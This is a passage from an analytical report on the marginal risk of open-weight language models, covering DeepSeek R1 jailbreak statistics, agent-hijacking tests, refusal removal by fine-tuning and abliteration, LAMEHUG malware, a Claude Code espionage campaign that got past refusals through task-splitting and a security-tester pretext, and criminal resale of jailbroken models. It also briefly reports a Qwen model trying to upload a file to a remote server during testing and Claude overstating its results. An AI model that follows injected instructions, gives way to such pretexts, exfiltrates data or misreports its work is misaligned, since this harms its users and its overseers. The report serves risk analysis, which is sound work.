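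They also tested R1 with and without the filter. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classed each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and agreed with human raters on more than 95% of a sample. They then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all answers.

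| Model | Unsafe, ordinary question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. Guo and colleagues called the model's built-in safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, which is fair for ordinary questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks. They also wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, although in their results the unfiltered model gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of those questions, more than any other model they compared.

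DeepSeek wrote the questions and ran the test itself, but a company has little motive to exaggerate its own model's failures, so the 85.9% figure is more credible than a flattering one would have been.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, but R1 had extra training that improved its reasoning, and it gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks much more often than V3. Guo and colleagues warned that better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo R1's protections. Their safety report covers how often R1 complies, which is only part of marginal risk. It doesn't test a maliciously fine-tuned copy or measure whether R1's answers would help an attacker more than a web search.

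### How often R1 refused in outside tests

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the first widely reported test on 31 January, eleven days after the release. According to Fortune (2025), they tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, which blocked none, while o1-preview gave harmful answers to 26%. Zero refusals in 50 prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but DeepSeek's own figures later supported the finding.

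*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test in which academic researchers sent 1,260 unsafe prompts to R1 and to a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. R1 gave unsafe answers to about 12% and o3-mini to about 1.2%. The researchers also found R1's unsafe answers more detailed and more severe. The R1 version they used was a 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which is strictly speaking a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output.

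OpenAI's policy filter rejected 44.8% of those prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini. Much of the measured safety therefore came from OpenAI's service and would disappear if OpenAI published o3-mini's weights.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), another academic group found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, in line with DeepSeek's own numbers. The group also had R1 write jailbreak prompts, which worked on R1 itself and on two small open-weight models with safety training, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If such prompts also worked on large closed models, an open-weight release could weaken other companies' safeguards, but the results don't cover those models.

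The US government published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested R1, an update called R1-0528, and the later DeepSeek V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 were closed, while OpenAI's gpt-oss was open-weight.

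When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, noted that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. That is the right way to test what a downloader can do, but it leaves out a filter that DeepSeek's customers would have encountered.

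CAISI's other headline result was about hijacking attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. These attacks hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Agents running R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running American frontier models. Ticong reported that agents using an R1 model tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of hijacking tests, against 4% for the American models. These attacks harm the person or company that chose to run R1. An attacker gains nothing from having the weights unless other people are using the model, so the result is mostly a reason for firms to be careful about which model they adopt.

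### What R1 could do

The tests above measured whether R1 would answer a harmful request. Fewer people measured whether its answers were worth having.

Anthropic routinely checks whether models will produce information relevant to biological weapons that is hard to find through Google or in textbooks. In February 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse on these checks than any other model the company had tested, and had no blocks at all against giving out such information. He said he did not think the model was dangerous yet, though later ones might be.

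The test left out information that is easy to look up, so it came closer to a comparison with web search than the jailbreak tests did. But Amodei gave no scores on the podcast and did not describe the questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the poor result came from what the model knew and how much from its willingness to answer. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, but his admission that the model was not yet dangerous ran against that interest, so it deserves some weight.

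CAISI's capability tests are better documented. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, lists the DeepSeek models' scores beside those of a newer Chinese model. The excerpt below gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
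| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |

R1 was close to the other models in science but far behind in hacking, where GPT-5 solved more than four times as many Cybench exercises as R1. At least for R1, this supports the 2024 judgment that open-weight models added little to the automated discovery of software flaws.

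Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and the administration's AI policy had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models. The choice of rival models suited that message, since GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. The scores therefore show how R1 compared with newer models by autumn, but are little evidence of how it compared with o1 in January. Still, CAISI's GPQA score for R1 is within about a point of DeepSeek's own 71.5%. Their results differ on software repair, where DeepSeek had reported 49.2% and CAISI 25.4%, probably because they used different software to let the model edit and test code.

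### Missing refusals and added ability

R1 shows why a model that is no more capable than a closed rival can still add risk. Suppose that someone wants help with a harmful task. Let H be the amount by which a model's full help improves their chances compared with searching the web, and p the probability that the model gives that help when asked. If an open-weight model and a closed one are equally able, H is the same for both, and the release adds roughly

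(p_open − p_closed) × H

DeepSeek's jailbreak results give p = 0.859 for R1 and 0.121 for o1. On those numbers, R1 would add about 74% of H, even if it could do nothing that o1 couldn't. If H is close to zero, the missing refusals hardly matter, because the answers help no more than a web search would. In 2025 outsiders measured p several times but barely measured H. None of the tests described here gave R1 to people and checked whether they got further with it. The jailbreak numbers are therefore good evidence that R1 lacked safeguards, but only weak evidence that it made serious harm more likely.

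Closed models' safeguards fail too, and repeated attempts make a failure more likely. If o1's safeguards fail 12.1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user has a 48% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 72% chance in ten. After about 15 attempts, the chance matches R1's failure rate on a single attempt. This calculation probably exaggerates a persistent user's chances, because real attempts are not independent and o1's safeguards may never fail on the most dangerous questions. It also ignores the developer's ability to detect repeated jailbreak attempts and close the account, an advantage of closed models that none of the prompt tests measured.

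Some closed models were also vulnerable to jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 30.4% of jailbreaks, almost the same rate as the open-weight Qwen2.5. R1's 85.9% rate is therefore better explained by DeepSeek having done little safety training than by the model's open weights.

A determined user can also strip the refusals from Qwen2.5, so its better refusals are a smaller advantage over R1 than they look. Better refusals in R1 would mainly have slowed people without technical skills, and even they can download a copy that someone else has altered. For users who already had unrestricted open-weight models, R1 mainly added reasoning ability. It solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 50.0% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Compared with o1, R1 mainly removed refusals, so a developer who used only o1 or only earlier open-weight models as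 a baseline would have missed one of these changes.

### R1 as part of the baseline

A closed developer that finds a weakness in its model can fix it for all its users at once, but DeepSeek could not do this with R1 because it had released the weights. CAISI found R1-0528, which DeepSeek published in May 2025, harder to jailbreak than the original, but anyone could keep using the January version and the six distilled models. DeepSeek had also explained its training method, so other developers could apply it to their own models.

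NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. When it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that winter, it compared the model with R1 on adoption as well as ability, and reported that the newer model had only 10% of R1's downloads a month after release.

Once the baseline includes R1, a later model with the same abilities and the same weak refusals adds no marginal risk. One developer's neglect of safeguards therefore lowers the standard for all later developers, a problem of cumulative risk that OpenAI had to face with gpt-oss. The same logic weakens the case for refusals in closed models, because a closed developer gains little by refusing a question that R1 answers equally well.

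This holds only up to R1's level of ability. In cybersecurity, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench exercises and R1 solved 16.7%, so GPT-5's refusals still blocked help that R1 could not give. The gap between closed and open-weight models was shrinking, though. By August 2025 the best open-weight score in CAISI's table was gpt-oss's 49.5%, about three times R1's. When NIST tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly eight months.

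Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the model developer Z.AI use R1 in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to argue that comparing a model with the baseline on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow. They recommend that developers test again whenever they change the training data, the later stages of training, the tools a model can use or how they release it. DeepSeek's own figures support that advice. V3 and R1 share a base model but differ in their later training, and the proportion of jailbreaks that produced an unsafe answer was 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1.

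## Qwen, modified copies and the recorded misuse of text models

DeepSeek made four of its six smaller R1 models by retraining versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. No Qwen release caused as much alarm as R1, but by 2026 people were downloading and modifying Qwen more than any other open-weight family. If open text models were adding much to crime or propaganda, some of the evidence should involve Qwen or copies of it.

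### How widely people use Qwen

Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to a company statement that Fortune (2026) reported. They range from models small enough for a laptop to Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba has published many of the smaller ones under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

Hugging Face published its own count on 14 August 2026. The table combines figures from that count reported by Fortune, The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* and Constellation Research. Derivatives are models that other people have built from the originals.

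| Developer | Downloads in 2026 (millions) | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 | about 58,000 |

The Meta derivatives figure is a calculation from Hugging Face's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many.

Alibaba claimed more, with 3 billion downloads and over 300,000 derivatives. Some of the difference may be real, because Hugging Face counts only its own traffic and Alibaba runs a rival download site, ModelScope. But Hugging Face's derivative count fits other evidence. The site recorded 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 38,000 to 45,000 over the period. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) put the total at 113,000 around the start of the year, and adding the lower figure gives almost exactly 151,000.

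None of these figures measures how many people use a model, because one user or automated system can download it many times, and a company that downloads it once may serve it to millions. They do show which models people, presumably including those with bad intentions, are likely to choose to modify.

Private use is also getting cheaper. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, compared it with the earlier Qwen3.7-Plus, which uses 17 billion. Alibaba also designed it to run on chips with little memory. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues named the cost of computing power as one thing that kept some people from using open-weight models, and designs like this lower that cost.

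### Alibaba tightens its licences

Alibaba has become less willing to give away its best models. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, its first major model without public weights, and in one week around the start of April 2026 it launched three more closed models. It made Qwen3.8-Max available to download in August 2026, but @IT reported that the licence restricted commercial use, while the 27-billion-parameter version kept the Apache licence. Xataka's *Los modelos abiertos de IA de China*, relaying Reuters, described the plan as a revenue share, under which companies earning above a certain amount from the model would have to negotiate a deal with Alibaba. Constantin noted that the licence on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next might not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

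Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed. On 4 December it published the weights of a much smaller model in the series, designed for people to run on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

A revenue-sharing clause does nothing to prevent misuse, because in practice it binds only companies that have lawyers and customers. Closing the largest model does make a difference, because attackers can then use it only through Alibaba's service, where Alibaba can monitor use and refuse requests. Neither measure takes the older weights out of circulation.

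Alibaba's motives for closing its models are hard to separate. Jordamøn pointed to money, including Alibaba's target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and the closures began well before the security worries of late 2026. But a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, linked the new model's stronger security measures to a series of incidents that had raised concern about open-weight models. The Canadian company Cohere reported one of them, saying that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. That incident concerned the model's own behaviour, which is outside what Kapoor and colleagues meant by marginal risk.

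Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba said its security measures included keeping training data about finding and fixing software flaws, removing data meant to build attack skills, and adding safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The data filtering is the more interesting measure for open-weight models because users can't simply switch it off. If Alibaba trained the small downloadable Qwen4 on the same filtered data, the released model would keep some of the protection. The filtering may not work for hacking, though, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

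### How people remove refusals

A developer usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge. Refusal training doesn't remove that knowledge. Anyone with the weights can continue the training on examples in which the model answers harmful requests, and it will refuse less and less. A cruder method, which hobbyists call abliteration, alters the weights directly to suppress refusals. Both methods give the user access to whatever the model had already learned about weapons or hacking, without adding to it.

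In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including Bommasani (2026), reviewed how well developers can protect a model's safeguards from fine-tuning. Each step of fine-tuning slightly adjusts the model's weights based on a batch of examples. Adversaries have consistently needed only dozens of steps to undo the best ordinary safety training and methods for making models forget dangerous material. Designers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods survive thousands of steps, but the best held out for only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

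Even resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps might not help much, because Casper and colleagues estimated that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They found that filtering training data was more durable when developers removed material on a whole scientific field, and less useful for simple habits such as refusing. A filtered model that can search the web or read documents may also recover much of the missing knowledge.

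As with R1, people who can't remove the refusals themselves can download a copy that someone else has modified. Casper and colleagues reported that people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. In a September 2025 opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also counted thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" copies on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of its release.

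These are round numbers, and an exact count would be hard to make because uploaders choose their own labels and one modified model may appear in many compressed versions. Even 10,000 such copies would be under 1% of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) hosted in 2025, though the share hardly matters because an attacker needs only one that works. The count also doesn't measure harm, since novelists and security staff use modified models to avoid refusals too.

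These copies simplify the marginal-risk comparison with closed models. An unmodified Qwen model refuses some requests, so p_open, the chance that the model helps when asked in the formula used above for R1, is below 1. For anyone willing to look for a modified copy, p_open is close to 1 regardless of Alibaba's safety training. Marginal risk then depends on how capable the model is, how often people can persuade closed models to help, and whether the developers of those closed models catch them.

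### LAMEHUG, the malware that called Qwen

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's team for responding to cyberattacks, identified a phishing campaign against the country's executive authorities. Attackers used a compromised email account to send a compressed file disguised as a ministry document. It contained a malicious program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists the program as used by APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. CERT-UA made the link to APT28 with only a "moderate level of confidence", Security Affairs' *LameHug* reported.

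The LAMEHUG malware contained plain-language descriptions of what the attackers wanted done, rather than the ready-made commands most malware carries. It sent these descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. According to The Hacker News (2025) and MITRE, the model replied with Windows commands that gathered information about the computer and collected documents, and LAMEHUG ran them. It then sent the results to the attackers.

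This is a confirmed case of a probable state group using an open-weight text model in a live operation, but it is weak evidence that open release made the operation possible, because the attackers did not run Qwen themselves. LAMEHUG reached it over the internet through Hugging Face's hosted service, which could in principle have logged the requests or blocked the account. Kapoor and colleagues had thought some monitoring possible at specialised hosts like this one.

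The requests were also mundane. System administrators routinely ask for commands that list a computer's hardware, and a closed model with strong refusals would probably have answered too. But some malware does call closed models, such as a family Google named HONESTCUE, which it reported was sending experimental requests to Gemini, Google's own closed model, for code to fetch and run further malware. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) covered the same development.

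The gain over older technology is also doubtful, because a competent programmer could have written LAMEHUG's commands into the program. Leaving them out may have made the file harder for antivirus software to recognise, but that advantage would be modest, and the Gemini version shares it.

### What closed developers have reported

The most serious recorded case of a language model being used for espionage involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes overstated its results,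 for instance by reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and notified the victims.

LAMEHUG used a model to write a few commands, while in this campaign a model carried out most stages of an intrusion. On the face of it, that difference supports those who say that the best closed models pose the greater danger because they can do more. The campaign also supports the case for closed release, since Anthropic was able to see it and end it by closing accounts, which would not have been possible if the attackers had run an equally capable model on their own servers.

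Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports describe attackers using AI steadily more and in more ways. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identified a shift from using AI to save time to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described productivity gains in researching targets, social engineering and malware development. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described an "industrial-scale application of generative models", drawing on incident response work and the group's own research as well as what Google saw in Gemini.

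*Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by a member of the Google team, reports that Google that month also identified, for the first time, a criminal group using an exploit it believed had been developed with AI's help. The exploit targeted a previously unknown software flaw. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had found no known case of attackers successfully automating the search for flaws with open-weight models. The Google case weakens the argument based on that absence, although AI help may fall short of automation, and the case is evidence of risk from open-weight models only if one of them was used.

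### What criminals buy and discuss

AI companies' reports on their own customers can only cover closed models. Criminal markets provide evidence from outside the companies, but it is mixed.

Several services that advertise themselves as independent, unrestricted models resell access to closed ones. Kriminal.ai promises "no filters, no guardrails" and publicly lists five price tiers. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reported that the security firm ThreatDown traced the service to Grok, xAI's closed model. Google found that another service, Xanthorox, also claimed to have its own models while relying on jailbroken commercial ones. An advertisement for an uncensored model is therefore poor evidence that the seller runs an open-weight one. The same caution applies to Luciferus, a subscription service sold on a hacking forum as an alternative to jailbreaking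 ChatGPT and Claude. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reported that the security company Sophos found Luciferus could generate malware.

Criminals also steal access to AI models. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises a study of 16 underground forums by the intelligence firm Bitsight, conducted from February to August 2026. One seller offered a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, which runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for its use. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 computers.

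Resold access to closed models appeals to buyers partly because of its low price. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, Google researchers found underground sellers offering access to leading closed models at discounts of up to 97%. At that rate, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account.

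These markets weaken the safety advantage of closed release. If a banned customer can return within an hour for a few dollars, the developer's control inconveniences them more than it stops them, and an open-weight release adds less risk by comparison. Kapoor and colleagues had made roughly this point when they told analysts not to assume that closed models' safeguards work, though they were thinking of jailbreaks. Stolen accounts also get around identity checks.

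Still, the demand for stolen keys shows that free open-weight models did not satisfy everyone. Jailbreaking remained the biggest topic on the forums Bitsight watched, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters during the study. Jailbreaking matters mainly for models whose refusals the user can't remove, so people would have little reason to bother with it if a modified open-weight model worked as well.

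That may be changing. Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Z.AI's GLM rose sharply, and said skilled actors were moving towards them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily the models complied, and some members removed refusals themselves. A reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, compared with $1.12 from the official service.

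Some groups also break into companies' cloud servers to run models at the victim's expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that one such case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. He did not name the model, but a group that installs a model on a server must have its weights, and unless it trained or stole the model, those weights were public.

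The table lists cases from 2025 and 2026 in which somebody identified the model or the kind of model. It includes CopyCop, a propaganda network discussed below.

| Case | Model | Open or closed | Who identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Open, on a hosted service | CERT-UA |
| Espionage against about thirty organisations | Claude | Closed | Anthropic |
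| HONESTCUE malware | Gemini | Closed | Google |
| North Korean research on targets | Gemini | Closed | Google |
| MONST3R-AI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | Closed, through stolen keys | Bitsight |
| Kriminal.ai | Grok | Closed | ThreatDown |
| Xanthorox | Commercial models | Closed, jailbroken | Google |
| Models on hacked servers | Unnamed | Almost certainly open | Google |
| CopyCop fake news sites | Modified Llama 3 | Open, self-hosted | Recorded Future |

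### Why the record undercounts open-weight models

The espionage campaign and the two Gemini entries in the table were each found by the company whose model was misused, so the table should not be read as a survey. A developer of a closed model can search its own logs for abuse, ban the accounts and publish what it learned. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) summarises a report that Anthropic produced this way in September 2026, covering misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse. Nobody could write an equivalent report for downloaded copies of Qwen, because Alibaba can see the requests that reach its own cloud but not what happens on other people's computers.

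CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* drew the same contrast after Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Casper and colleagues wrote that the decentralised use of open-weight models in general makes it hard for researchers to track the models' spread and effects, and therefore makes cost-benefit analysis harder.

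A simple calculation shows how little a thin record proves. Suppose that people have misused a model n times, and that investigators have a chance d of discovering each case and tracing it to that model. If the cases are independent, the probability that the public record contains none of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If an open-weight model is misused 100 times and each case has a 1% chance of being traced, there is a 37% chance that none is recorded. If a closed developer catches 10% of the abuse on its own service, it has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of missing all 100 cases. These detection rates are invented, but the difference between them is plausible. If it holds, an empty record is informative for a closed model but nearly uninformative for an open-weight one.

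The same reasoning applies to shares. If investigators are r times as likely to discover misuse of a closed model as of an open-weight one, then

true ratio of open to closed cases = r × recorded ratio

If one in ten recorded cases of misuse involved an open-weight model, the true share would depend on how much more likely misuse of closed models is to be recorded. If it were nine times as likely, open-weight models would account for half of all misuse. If it were three times as likely, they would account for a quarter. Nobody has measured this difference, so the recorded cases don't show whether open or closed models account for more misuse.

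A few investigators have tried to reduce the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on a developer noticing misuse. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Cisco's threat researchers collected logs of prompts from attackers' own computers. But Cisco analysed the use of cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the study can't show what proportion of attackers worked with local models. Others have monitored forums, but the same Bitsight study shows that forum talk can be a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, and police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of that drop.

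Open-weight models are almost certainly under-represented in the record of misuse, and they barely appear in developers' own threat reports because of who writes them. Evidence from outside the AI companies doesn't suggest that open-weight models dominated criminal use before mid-2026, since criminals were still buying and selling stolen access to closed models. But rising interest in GLM and DeepSeek suggests a shift toward open-weight models, and a move to local models will probably enter the record late, through reports from victims.

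### Spear-phishing

LAMEHUG mostly fits the 2023 brief's argument that a phishing email does its damage through the attached malware, whoever wrote the text. The harm came from a program that somebody had to open, and it did not depend on polished writing. The attackers' best asset was probably the compromised account, because a message from a genuine address is harder to filter out.

Recorded use by state hackers suggests that models help more with preparation than with writing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reported that an Iranian group, APT42, used generative AI to find official email addresses and research potential business partners so that it could approach a target with a credible story. A North Korean group, UNC2970, used Gemini to build profiles of valuable targets from public information. The brief focused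 more on bulk emails than on this kind of research, which used to take an analyst hours per victim. Good research also makes some technical defences less relevant, because an attacker who wins someone's trust may be able to ask for what they want without sending an attachment.

None of this shows how many more people fell for such approaches. On the forums Bitsight tracked, mentions of phishing fell by 8.5% and mentions of the criminal chatbots WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%, while discussion of AI grew by 45%. These figures give no sign of a rush into phishing because the messages had become easier to write.

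The Gemini cases also involve a closed model, and most of the work in them looks like ordinary office research. An open-weight model with web search could do much of it without Google monitoring the user, so the added risk would again come from the lack of monitoring.

### Disinformation

The first solid evidence supported the brief's claim that distribution, not writing, limits disinformation. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The operators produced more text in better English, but OpenAI said its models did not appear to have meaningfully increased their small audiences.

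In September 2025 the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, was generating its articles with its own copies of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, modified to remove the refusals, instead of relying on Western AI companies. The network had set up more than 300 websites that year. Of the recorded cases, this one comes closest to what critics of open release had predicted. OpenAI can close the account of an operation that depends on its service, as it did with the five in 2024, but Meta can't withdraw Llama from an operation that runs it on its own machines.

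CopyCop's 300 websites do not refute the brief, however, because the number of websites measures production, not readership. The brief would be wrong if an open model had brought the network substantially more readers than human writers or a closed model could have. More recent reports have the same limitation. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists influence campaigns among the uses of Claude that it found, and Maier remarked that a chatbot can help create a network of fake news sites in minutes, but the brief had already conceded that production would be faster.

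Testing the claim properly requires evidence that is split between companies. An AI developer can see who generated the text but not how many people read it. Social media platforms have the readership data, but they usually can't tell which model wrote the posts. If the model is self-hosted, the developer can't see who generated the text either. OpenAI could say something about audiences in 2024 because it knew which operations to look for.

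The brief also separates writing from distribution too sharply. Platforms find fake accounts partly by spotting repeated text, and a model that gives every account its own wording makes that harder. If platforms catch a constant share of posts, more posts also mean more readers, as with phishing emails and mail filters. So text models could loosen the limit on distribution as well as the one on writing. The brief's argument holds best where platforms invest in finding coordinated accounts by other means, such as shared payment details or login patterns, and platforms can stop investing in that.

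## gpt-oss and marginal risk as a test before release

Investigators see little of what people do with an open-weight model on their own machines, so a developer's best chance to measure the danger comes before release. OpenAI documented its attempt with gpt-oss in unusual detail. On 5 August 2025 the company published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

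According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller model needs 16 GB. With tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 95.2% for o3, OpenAI's much larger closed reasoning model. On software repair, it scored 62.4% and o3 scored 69.1%.

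Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the launch twice. In June, he attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, a week before the new launch date, he said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). OpenAI's Aidan Clark wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not retire the model later as it retires closed ones (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

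### Two questions before release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had recently begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

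OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, as released, did not reach High in any of the three areas. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models as a group.

The first question sets an absolute limit. The second measures marginal risk against a baseline of every open-weight model already available. Kapoor and colleagues had left the choice of baseline open, and Meta's researchers had chosen one only informally for Llama 3.1. OpenAI made its baseline an explicit part of a release decision.

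Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explained in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about the model after release. I expect that reason to support a strict absolute limit on risk at least as well, since nobody can correct a mistake. OpenAI applied both marginal and absolute tests, so this matters mainly for developers who use only the marginal one.

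### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that a determined attacker won't use the model as released. They proposed an alternative called malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result.

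The researchers first assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing time, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money, because the attacker's budget would cover the training. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train, or about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

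OpenAI next removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of ability on tests such as GPQA. This showed that gpt-oss's safety training could be undone once the weights were public, and hundreds of uncensored copies soon followed, as OpenAI had assumed they would.

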